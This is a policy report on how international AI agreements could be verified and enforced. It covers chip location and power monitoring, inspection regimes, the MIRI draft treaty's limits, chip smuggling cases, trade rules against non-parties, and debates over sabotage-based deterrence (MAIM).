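Interviews and whistleblower protections also need no new technology, and they can reveal violations of all three kinds of agreement. They work best against large projects. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Their draft treaty would cancel any contract that forbids employees to report violations, and would offer informants and their families asylum. But Baker and colleagues point out that nobody knows how effective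 these methods would be, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

Intelligence agencies already watch foreign AI projects and would keep doing so under any agreement. The main drawback of relying on their intelligence in a multilateral agreement is that a government may accuse another but be unwilling to reveal its source, so the remaining members can't judge whether the accusation is true.

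Governments can also require chips to support location checks. A chip responds to messages from several servers at known locations, and inspectors measure how long each response takes. A signal in glass fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. The chip signs its responses with a secret key. If the owner extracts the key, another machine near the server can respond instead, so Scher and Thiergart think this method needs chips with better protection.

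The least developed part of verification is finding out what a chip computes. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which the operator records everything its chips do and inspectors rerun a sample of the work to check the records. The operator then shows that the recorded work leaves too little chip time for a violation. Inspectors need to rerun the work on a computing cluster that both sides trust not to leak their code and data, and no such cluster exists.

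A simpler option is to restrict the chips' network connections. Chips that train a model together exchange large amounts of data, while a model answering users sends out comparatively little. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips keep fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The group could still serve customers but would be of little use in a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing equipment, along with continued access to the site.

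To check a closed model under kind B, inspectors could have the developer compute a short fingerprint of the model's weights, which changes if anyone alters the weights. They would test the model inside a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved, and later compare its fingerprint with that of the model customers use. Simple versions of this check may be available soon, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

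| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | The number of chips at a declared site | Usable now | Gives little evidence of what the chips compute |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that insiders know about | Usable now | Depends on insiders being willing to talk |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret projects | In use | Other members can't check the sources |
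| Response times | A chip's approximate location | Needs better-protected chips | An owner with the key can fake the answer |
| Limits on network links | That a group of chips can't usefully join a large training run | Needs minor changes to equipment | Inspectors need continued access |
| Repeating declared work | Whether the operator's records are true | Needs development | Requires a cluster that rivals trust |
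| Current and power sensors | Whether a chip departs from its declared work | Early tests | Nobody has shown that they work across a large site |
| Network taps and security features in chips | Detailed records of a chip's work | Needs years of development | Rivals must trust the hardware |

Estimates of the delay vary. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one device for monitoring existing chips in less than two years. A year later, Scher and colleagues had seen little progress on security features in chips and expected these features to take another two to five years. Chips with the features would then have to replace older ones, unless engineers could retrofit the older ones.

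### What the tests of 2026 add

Scher and Thiergart doubted that inspectors could reliably tell what a chip was doing from external measurements such as power consumption, at least against a determined government. They thought it might be feasible if inspectors first had temporary access to the operator's code. Several researchers tested related methods on a small scale in 2026 and got encouraging results.

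Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. He recorded the current while the chip did permitted work (running a small language model or sitting idle) and trained software to flag anything that looked different. In the test, the chip also ran 188 training episodes hidden within its permitted work, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The software caught all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

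The false alarm rate is less certain than it looks, because the chip was idle for more than eight of those hours. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would give inspectors more than 1,100 an hour. They would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips departing from their declared work at once, a method Kimpson did not test. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something the operator had not declared, which could be an innocent change of plan.

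Kimpson summarises two other studies from 2026 that trained software on examples of forbidden as well as permitted work. Gargiulo and Kulp's software distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy for types of model it was not trained on, and Rahman and Tajdari's reached 98% across nine types of chip. In all three studies, some forms of disguise or bad baseline data weakened detection, so inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and keep testing their monitors.

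*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster of chips, without needing a processor that both sides trust. This would reduce the problem of rivals suspecting each other's hardware. The method does not help with undeclared clusters, which the paper leaves aside.

Governments could try some of these methods before they have an agreement to verify. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using American export controls as a trial. Officials would locate exported chips by measuring their response times, compare a buyer's declared use with its line of business, and audit how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer. The trial would show how often the methods fail, but in conditions very different from those of a treaty. Because the system would be designed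 to enforce American controls, Chinese officials would probably see it as a weapon against them, and would want to help design its successor.

### The numbers in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues turned these methods into treaty rules. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval for those above 10²², and limits further training of models that predate the treaty to 10²³ FLOP. The last limit is meant to stop developers from greatly improving the open-weight models already in circulation.

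A government that wants to allow a training run between the two main limits has to give the technical body the training code, the data and an estimate of the computation. The American and Chinese inspectors who decide on the run check that the developer uses only methods on an approved list, and they may not take data or storage devices away. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and can order a pause if the model's abilities look dangerous.

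The rules for chips apply to any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s. Governments would have to do the following:

- Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, they move these clusters into declared facilities and submit a register with the location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers of the chips.
- They update the register at least every 90 days.
- They give at least 14 days' notice before moving chips, and wait for approval.
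- They treat broken chips as working ones until inspectors have confirmed their destruction.

The last rule prevents a government from reporting chips as broken and then using them elsewhere.

The 16-chip limit is related to the training thresholds. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running efficiently, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small unregistered cluster could therefore complete a run without the required approval, but would struggle to complete a forbidden one.

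The same calculation shows how accurate the bookkeeping at a large site would have to be. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 11,700 chip-days, where a chip-day is one chip working for one day. A declared site with 10,000 H100s has 900,000 chip-days available in a 90-day quarter, so a forbidden run would use only 1.3% of them. Inspectors would have to account for almost 99% of the site's chip time to rule one out. If the ban began at 10²⁶ FLOP instead, the site could not complete a forbidden run in a quarter, even using all its chips full-time. A strict limit is therefore much harder to verify than a loose one, and the parties would have to keep making it stricter as training methods improved.

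### Who should inspect

If each of n parties inspects all the others, there are

n(n − 1)

relations between an inspecting country and an inspected one. Two parties have 2 and nine have 72. Each relation needs rules on visas, equipment, access and secrecy, and a country with large data centres might receive eight foreign teams. The real number would be lower if some members had nothing to inspect. If only four of the nine had relevant sites, there would be 4 × 8 = 32 relations, which is still a lot.

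A joint inspectorate would need only nine relationships, one with each member. It could apply the same standard everywhere, and it would let countries without their own expertise use its findings. But members would find it hard to trust the inspectors, because a single data centre may hold model weights, customers' data and military work, and an inspector could be working for an intelligence agency. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose secrets and concentrate power. They recommend limiting verification to large amounts of computing power and using equipment that every side has examined.

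A joint body would need similar limits. Its equipment could analyse data at the site and release only a finding, such as "no undeclared work". The host could reject individual inspectors, and staff who leaked secrets could face prosecution, as IAEA staff can. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that published work on verification can help people evade it, so the body might also want to keep some of its methods secret. However, a government would find it harder to trust equipment it had not been allowed to examine.

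*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws lessons from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the international body that inspects chemical sites, among other regimes. OPCW inspectors are a useful precedent because they also visit private companies with trade secrets. But a company can show that it has no chemical weapons without revealing much that would help a foreign competitor, whereas an AI inspector might need to examine code and weights, which are the developer's most valuable property.

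Under the MIRI draft, a joint technical body coordinates inspections in every country, while the United States and China also run their own checks. With nine parties, the joint body covers nine countries and the two powers each check the other eight, which makes 25 inspection relationships in all.

| | National inspection | Joint body | Mixed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations among nine parties | 72 | 9 | 25 |
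| Outsiders who may see a site's secrets | Up to eight governments | The body's staff | The body's staff, the United States and China |
| Main attraction | Each government relies on its own people | One standard for all | The two leading powers have a second source |
| Main objection | Small states can't afford it, and hosts face many teams | Rivals must trust the staff | Other members have to trust two powerful competitors |

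The other members would have good reason to dislike how information is shared. The technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to Washington and Beijing. A South Korean company's records would therefore go to two foreign governments, while South Korea would have no equivalent right to American or Chinese records.

The draft's rules for suspected violations are also weakest for the United States and China, where they matter most, because the Executive Council decides by consensus and either country could block an inspection of itself. A government accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the accuser, the council can order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host must open the site within 24 hours, and inspectors may search people and vehicles leaving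 it in the meantime. Each country can receive at most 20 such visits a year.

The drafters modelled these visits on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a better rule for deciding whether they go ahead. A challenge inspection under the convention proceeds unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. An AI agreement could adopt the same rule, but it would work only with a larger council. On a council of two, the accused could not be outvoted, but it also could not stop a visit without the accuser's vote.

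The best system depends on the kind of agreement. An agreement on incident warnings would need only a small joint office to record who reported what and when. A release rule needs evaluators, who can work in national institutes as long as other members can repeat their tests. For a limit on training, the mixed system is the most realistic choice, because neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to rely on an organisation it doesn't control for its security. In return, the other members could ask that the joint body give them the same findings as the two powers and include their nationals in its inspection teams.

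### How many sites to visit

The MIRI draft calls for continuous monitoring at every declared site. A cheaper agreement might rely on random visits. Suppose the members have declared 40 sites, one of which is breaking the rules, and inspectors visit ten each quarter. If a visit to the offending site always reveals the violation, the chance of detection is 10/40, or 25%, in each quarter. Over a year it is

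1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴ ≈ 68%

That might deter a company, but a government that expected a decisive advantage could accept a 32% chance of getting away with it for a year.

If inspectors overlook the violation half the time, their chance of finding the offender within a year falls to 41%. The chance also falls as the agreement covers more sites. With 200 declared sites and the same ten visits a quarter, it would be only 19%, and inspectors would need to make 50 visits a quarter to bring it back to 68%. New members with many data centres would therefore have to contribute inspectors or money.

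It would be better for inspectors to visit most of the 40 sites once a year and choose some of those at random for a second visit. They could reach all 40 in a year by never visiting one twice, but the operator of a site visited in January would then know that nobody was coming back until the next year.

Any system of visits can miss short violations. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a site with 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in just over a day. Inspectors who arrived a month later would find the site doing ordinary work. Random visits are therefore useful mainly for checking cameras, sensors and logs that have been recording between visits.

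### Sites that nobody has declared

Random visits cannot find a site that is not on the list. If a cheating government were equally likely to use a declared or an undeclared site, the 68% chance of detection would fall to 34%. A government that understood the system would choose an undeclared site.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and concludes that hidden sites are the most likely point of failure. The proposals focus more on monitoring known facilities. Satellites can usually find a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s or more, because it draws at least about 10 megawatts and needs a conspicuous cooling plant. One automated search of satellite images found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Four sites are a very small sample, but smaller data centres do look more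 like ordinary buildings.

The table combines their description of hidden sites with the speed that Scher and colleagues assume. It shows how long a site would need to exceed the MIRI draft's limit and the 10²⁷ FLOP limit that two of the other proposals use.

| Site's computing power, in H100s | Appearance from outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary cooling units | 4 months | 320 years |
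| 1,000 | A building with cooling like a hospital's | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | A building with an unusually large cooling plant | 1.2 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | A very large site that is difficult to conceal | 3 hours | 4 months |

These times assume that large clusters work as efficiently as small ones. At the lower speed used earlier to estimate how many chips a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs, they would all be about two and a half times longer. At either speed, satellites would help greatly in policing a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP but very little with one of 10²⁴. But the higher limit would be easier to verify mainly because it forbids so little, since it would allow models trained with fifteen times as much computation as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5.

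A government that deliberately hid a site could evade detection better than the table suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten think that satellites and other methods could miss a disguised site with the equivalent of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They add that intelligence agencies may have abilities that public research does not reflect.

Chip records offer a way around this. Scher and Thiergart prefer looking for missing chips to looking for secret buildings, because few companies make the chips. If factory and customs records show that a country received 100,000 chips and its register lists 97,000, inspectors can ask about the other 3,000 without knowing where they are. They would need to ask quickly, since 3,000 H100s could exceed the MIRI limit in four days.

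The main gap in verification is the existing stock of chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the rest, but that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for. One per cent of those untraced chips could complete a forbidden training run in just over a day. If the parties tracked every new chip from the factory, the agreement would become easier to verify each year, even if some old chips were never found, because old chips wear out and fall behind newer ones.

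### Whether existing evaluators could supply the evidence

The national AI institutes could provide much of the evidence needed to verify a release rule, since they already test models for dangerous capabilities. They couldn't verify a limit on training, because testing a model doesn't show whether its developer has trained another. They could also help judge whether an incident warning is technically plausible.

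The institutes' international network could agree on methods and arrange for institutes to repeat one another's tests. This would help with the conflict of interest when an institute evaluates a company from its own country. If the British institute repeated a random quarter of the American institute's tests, for example, a pattern of lenient results would soon show. The network would give an inspectorate useful evidence but could not replace one, because it has no power to demand access to a model and China was not among its founders.

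The White House Accord on Super Intelligence might provide another source. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

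An outside auditor would be well placed to check records that foreign inspectors may never see. The auditor could confirm that a company tested a model before releasing it, that the tested and released versions had the same fingerprint, and that the company reported every serious incident in its log. These checks would be valuable for agreements of kinds A and B. Other governments could rely on them only if the company could not dismiss the auditor for an unwelcome finding and the auditor had permission to report abroad. An inspectorate would also want to repeat some of the checks itself. Even then, the accord would cover only six American companies.

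China probably wouldn't trust an auditor hired by an American company any more than it would trust a verdict from the G7. The United States would be just as reluctant to accept a Chinese institute's assurance about a Chinese company, so each government would want to see the evidence.

Financial auditing offers a precedent. In 2022, after refusing for more than a decade, China let the American audit regulator examine the working papers of accounting firms in mainland China. The inspectors worked in Hong Kong, and the United States had threatened to remove Chinese companies from its stock exchanges if it could not inspect their auditors. China will therefore sometimes open sensitive records to foreigners when refusing would harm its interests and the arrangements respect its sovereignty. An AI agreement would have to offer a comparable incentive, such as access to chips, and give Chinese inspectors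 similar rights in the United States.

China would most easily accept G7 results that it could reproduce, which is possible for open-weight models but not for closed American ones. The protected testing that Scher and Thiergart describe might eventually solve this problem, because both governments could approve the test and receive the same result without either obtaining the model. Until chips are secure enough for that, American and Chinese evaluators would probably have to watch the test together in the same room.

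## Dealing with countries that stay outside

Inspectors can enter a country only if its government lets them in, and a government outside the agreement has not promised to do so. Members can reward countries for joining, penalize them for staying outside, block their access to chips or, in the most extreme proposals, destroy what they build. How far members would need to go depends on the kind of agreement. Few governments would use force because a country failed to report an incident, but a single determined outsider could defeat a limit on training.

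### Why a government might refuse

Some governments would object to any foreign control. Many more would object to a treaty that let American and Chinese inspectors block a training run in any member country than to an incident channel. Others would ask who wrote the rules and who could change them, as India did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government hoping to build its own AI industry might also see a limit as a way of closing the market just before its companies could enter.

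A government can also gain by staying outside the agreement, because it benefits from the members' restraint without accepting the same limits. If the members restricted open-weight releases, companies that wanted to publish their models might move to its country. If the members stopped large training runs, it could hire from the thousands of skilled researchers who would be looking for work. A government has much less to gain from refusing to join an incident channel, apart from secrecy.

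### Builders and governments that fail to police

The right response to a country outside the agreement depends on what its government is doing. The government may be training a forbidden model in a state laboratory, in which case teaching its customs officers to enforce a ban would not stop it. Another government may have no such project but lack the laws or staff to find a company that is training one, and threatening it with sabotage would be absurd.

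The members may not know at first which case they face. A reasonable test is to show the government the evidence and watch what it does. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, provides an example. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. A study the next year traced roughly half the increase to eastern China. China was a party to the protocol and had banned production, but factories were apparently making the gas illegally. The authorities inspected factories and tightened enforcement, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. Punishing China as a deliberate violator might have made it less willing to cooperate.

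A government that could stop the activity but earns money from it is harder to deal with. Members could offer help with a deadline, and restrict trade with the industry involved if the government missed it. They would have no reason to treat the whole country as hostile.

### What members can offer

The mildest approach is to offer members benefits that outsiders do not get, such as access to advanced models, computing power and help with defence.

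Access to closed models is worth less while open-weight models trail them by only a few months, because an outsider can download a slightly older substitute. A rule restricting open-weight releases would make access more valuable by leaving outsiders without new models to download. But a government would be unwise to rely on access that one country can cut off, as Washington did in June 2026, and the G7's trusted partners scheme never resolved that risk. A guarantee from both American and Chinese suppliers would be more convincing.

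Computing power is easier to guarantee and not very expensive by industry standards. If the members gave each of 50 countries 1,000 H100 chips, at the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per chip, the hardware would cost about $1.6 billion, and the chips would make up about 0.3% of the world's AI computing power. Buildings, electricity and staff would add a great deal to the cost. The chips would also have to stay in monitored facilities, or the gift would help recipients break the rules. Members could instead offer remote use of their own data centres. They could withdraw this access if a government left, which also makes the offer less attractive.

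Members should be careful about withholding help with cyber defence from countries outside the agreement. If members find a flaw in widely used software and repair it only at home, attackers can take over machines in those countries and use them against members. Members would do better to share such repairs with everyone and reserve other services, such as emergency response teams and early access to models that find flaws, for countries that join.

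All this depends on companies as well as governments, since companies own most of the models and chips. The clearest sign of failure would be countries accepting the benefits but never passing the laws they promised.

### Trade rules against non-parties

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, restricts its parties' trade with non-parties according to how dangerous a chemical is. Parties may not send non-parties any chemical on the first list, which includes nerve agents. Since 2000, they also may not trade with non-parties in chemicals on the second list, which covers important ingredients with some commercial uses. The third list covers chemicals that industry uses in large quantities. To export these to a non-party, a seller needs a certificate from the buyer's government stating what the chemical is for and that nobody will re-export it. The parties considered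 banning this trade completely but never did.

The threat seems to have mattered in the United States. The American chemical industry supported the convention, and its trade association warned that staying out could cost companies up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect. The industry was one of several influences, as two presidents had also backed the convention. Today 193 states are parties. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed, and Israel has signed but not ratified. Egypt ties its refusal to Israel's nuclear weapons, and lost chemical sales are unlikely to outweigh that security concern. Syria joined only in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and later used chemical weapons again.

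The Montreal Protocol's trade rules were broader. Parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties, then stop exporting to them, and later stop importing products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-party was exempt if it could show that it followed the limits. The negotiators also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a controlled solvent. They dropped the idea in 1993 because customs officers could not detect any trace in the finished product.

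South Korea had been expanding its production of the chemicals but joined in 1992. Duncan Brack, who studied the trade rules for the British institute Chatham House, attributed this to the prospect of losing exports. Taiwan, which could not join, cut its use anyway. China and India had refused to join without money and technology. In 1990 the parties created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The economist Scott Barrett credits the trade restrictions with much of the protocol's wide membership. But the restrictions and the fund began at almost the same time, so it is hard to say how much either would have achieved alone.

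They probably strengthened each other. Let s be the share of a country's trade that is with members. Joining costs the country c, in inspections and abandoned projects, and brings benefits B. Outside, it loses t·s through trade restrictions but gains g·s from being free while its competitors are bound. It does better by joining if

B + t·s > c + g·s

If t is larger than g, this holds once s exceeds

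s* = (c − B) / (t − g)

Suppose c is 4, B is 1, t is 10 and g is 4, in any unit of value. The country joins once members account for half its trade. If the members raise B to 2.5, it joins once they account for a quarter. Larger benefits can therefore bring in the early members whose trade then puts pressure on the rest. But if g is larger than t, every new member makes staying outside more attractive. That could easily happen under an agreement of kind C, because the last country free to train large models might gain a decisive lead.

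Members of an AI agreement could refuse to buy AI services from countries outside it or to sell them cloud services. Members could check where a service was hosted, but like the customs officers in 1993, they could not tell whether a foreign company had used a forbidden model to design a drug or write its accounting software. The restrictions would also reduce members' own trade, and the United States and China would both have to apply them, since either could replace much of what the other withheld. A sudden rise in sales through intermediaries in member countries would suggest that the restrictions were not working.

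### Limits on chips and cloud access

Denying outsiders the means to train AI would not require their consent. The MIRI draft reserves large groups of AI chips for its parties and relies on export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to stop everyone else from acquiring such groups. The best evidence on how well these controls work comes from the restrictions that the United States has enforced on China since 2022, with many exceptions.

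Criminal cases point to a large illegal trade in AI chips. According to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*, the US Justice Department has brought roughly six smuggling cases, and in August 2026 Taiwan charged several people in a case involving 74 servers worth about $40 million. If each server held eight chips as fast as an H100, even this small consignment could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, in about 20 days.

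In the largest case, prosecutors allege that employees of the American server maker Super Micro diverted servers to China through a Bangkok company called OBON. The employees allegedly used a hairdryer to peel the labels off real machines, then stuck the labels on dummies for inspectors to find. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, citing a Bloomberg report, puts sales to OBON at about $2.5 billion. GZERO Media puts the value of the servers allegedly sent to China illegally by the employees at $510 million, so the two figures probably cover different parts of the trade.

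A simple power calculation could have raised suspicion. At the H100 price used above, $2.5 billion buys about 80,000 chips, which need at least 80 megawatts. That is close to the 100 megawatts of data centre space that officials say OBON lacked. All of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation. Nvidia replied that a young company's growth plan in a friendly country is not a warning sign. Companies do order equipment before their buildings are ready, but an exporter could hold back delivery until the power was connected.

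Inspections after delivery have been weak. GZERO Media notes that Nvidia and Super Micro often leave them to local sales staff, who have an incentive to sell, and prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing the company's chips. He blamed a complicated supply chain, according to The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*.

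Until November, American rules let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in data centres abroad, so many did not need to smuggle them. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said Moonshot AI had used such chips in Thailand. According to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, the new American rule also requires licences for chip exports to five more countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Washington then blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that it had investigated for over two years on suspicion of diverting chips.

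Chips sold within the United States can also reach companies abroad. A CBS investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's summary, *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

Chips pass through these countries, but their governments are not known to be building forbidden models. Requiring a license for every sale treats honest buyers there as suspects. The United States could instead exempt countries that check cloud customers' identities and let inspectors count chips. Washington would lose some control, but those governments would have a reason to do the policing themselves.

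The American controls also show that a government can easily undermine its own restrictions. Business Standard reports that the Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Epoch AI's central estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The figures are not strictly comparable, because they use different units and approved chips may never be shipped, but the administration seems to have approved exports on at least the scale of the smuggling.

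Restrictions also encourage substitutes. Huawei said in September that its next AI chip would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, and DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei's chips. The Standard notes that Huang had used this argument against the restrictions, though his company also had sales to lose. Under a US–China agreement, Beijing would have to stop Huawei from supplying outsiders. Huawei currently makes too few chips for such sales to matter much, but that could change within the life of a treaty. Cooperation from the other countries in the supply chain would be just as important. Members would know that the controls were failing if a non-party trained a model that its known chips could not have produced.

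### Protective actions in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft lets a member use force if sanctions and chip controls fail. Article XII allows "Protective Actions" against any state or group when there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence or is about to start. A member could sabotage a project with a cyberattack, seize chips or bomb a data centre. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies the member must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

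The draft also bars the attacker from annexing territory or trying to overthrow a government, and requires it to keep harm to civilians as low as is practical. The attacker must state publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it must stop once the coalition confirms that the threat has gone. A government that leaves the treaty remains a possible target. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues argue that spelling out these terms makes the threat of attack more effective and harder to abuse.

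The power is much wider than it first appears, because the draft's definitions include a presumption that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. That presumption would cover even a non-party state that trained a translation model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half what the paper estimates for DeepSeek-R1. The proportionality requirement ought to prevent an air strike in such a case, but the member planning the strike is the first to judge whether it is proportionate.

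The council reviews the action only afterwards, and the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Members promise not to treat a justified action as aggression, but a country outside the treaty has made no such promise and could fight back. The draft cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which many lawyers say applies only after an attack or when one is about to happen.

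False accusations are a serious risk because most countries outside the agreement would be innocent. Suppose that 20 countries are outside and one is building a forbidden system. Intelligence agencies have a 90% chance of detecting it and a 5% chance of wrongly suspecting each of the others. On average, they would rightly suspect 0.9 countries and wrongly suspect 0.95, so an accusation would be slightly more likely to be false than true. An inspection could show whether the accusation was true, but the accused country has not agreed to inspections.

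Scher and colleagues cite the computer sabotage of Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025 as precedents. These show that states are willing to carry out such attacks, but not that the attacks work. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq moved towards a secret weapons programme with more money and staff, according to the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on Iraqi sources. An attack on a data centre might fail in a similar way if the target country responded by dividing its chips among small sites, which satellites have difficulty finding.

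### Deterrence through sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage one another's AI projects whether or not a treaty allows it. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), no government would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, so each would threaten to disrupt any project that came close, and these threats would deter all of them from trying. The threats would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

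Governments would tell each other what would provoke them, above all a project in which AI systems design their successors without human help. They would build data centres far from cities, avoid protecting them so heavily that a rival felt forced to attack early, and gradually add inspections.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that states could retaliate reliably or know who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that the scheme is preventive, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation. They argue that a state can therefore disrupt a project without having to retaliate or identify an attacker.

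Jason Ross Arnold raises an objection that is harder to answer in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He argues that chips and data centres reveal too little about how advanced a project is, since a better algorithm may matter more. A government might therefore attack a harmless cloud service or miss the breakthrough it feared. Spying to prevent such mistakes looks much like spying to steal the technology. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. That is fair, but governments that have prepared sabotage and promised to use it can move more quickly from a misreading to an attack.

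Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND point out that a country that halts its programme loses roughly what it would lose if a rival destroyed it. The threat therefore may not deter. Suppose that the programme costs K, that success is worth V to the government, and that it has a chance q of surviving sabotage. It does better by continuing if

q·V > K

Even a 10% chance of success would be enough to make the project worthwhile if the government valued success at more than ten times the cost. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the government would also have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow the project and reveal its intentions. This raises the cost and lowers the chance of success, but the value of success is enormous if it means dominating every rival.

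MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that governments may be unable to monitor the proposed red lines, and questions whether sabotage could prevent progress. The researcher David Abecassis thinks AI systems designing their successors could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put this at months or years. They add that vague threats can also work, because nobody has tested exactly which cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a military response.

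*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to a race but warns that it could become very unstable if AI projects became able to resist sabotage and missile strikes were the only threat left. But a data centre that a rival's agents can disrupt may also be easier for thieves to enter. Data centres built underground and unexplained failures that governments blamed on one another would be signs that deterrence was breaking down.

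Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that this kind of regime is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects. The United States and China might meet that condition, but most outsiders would not. The two powers would be telling these countries what they may build without facing the same threat of sabotage in return. A nuclear-armed outsider could respond more dangerously. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work.

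Some RAND researchers would rather make countries less afraid of falling behind in AI. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to discourage conflict through resilience. Members could take this approach towards outsiders without anyone's consent, by repairing software, protecting power grids and preparing for epidemics. It would be less effective against an AI system that nobody could control, which is MIRI's main worry.

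### Whether the rules protect those who wrote them

Qi Haotian, writing in the same collection as Chan, argues that because developing countries fear being held back, controls should target only clearly defined dangerous uses. He would put more effort into helping governments regulate AI than into limiting its spread in general. Qi writes from China, whose companies would be among the protected leaders. But the Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, took a similar position in its Havana Declaration of September 2023. It rejected technological monopolies and said that countries dominant in information technology should not use that position to hold back others' development.

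The MIRI draft gives these countries grounds for complaint. American and Chinese companies could keep using models they trained before the treaty, including some that exceed its limit on training computation. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 66 times as much computation as the draft allows. A Brazilian or Kenyan company could not train an equivalent without a special exemption. Joining the treaty would not give Brazil or Kenya a right to use GPT-5 either, because the draft grants access to another party's model only if the owner agrees.

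Supporters can reply that a country with no prospect of building such a model gives up little and would gain protection, computing power and useful services. The Montreal Protocol suggests such a bargain can work. It gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its original limits, and its fund has collected more than $4 billion. Developing countries hold half the seats on the committee that runs the fund, and any decision that goes to a vote needs the support of a majority of the members who represent them.

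However, nobody can calculate what a country loses by never having its own AI industry, whereas the parties could calculate what it cost a refrigerator factory to change chemicals. No fund could credibly promise to make up for the loss of an industry. The bargain would be fairer if access to models were a right, if recipients helped run the fund, and if the founders had to retire or share their own models above the limit. Many countries without large AI companies might then find joining worthwhile. India, France and the United Arab Emirates have greater ambitions and would probably care more about who sets the limit and when it ends.

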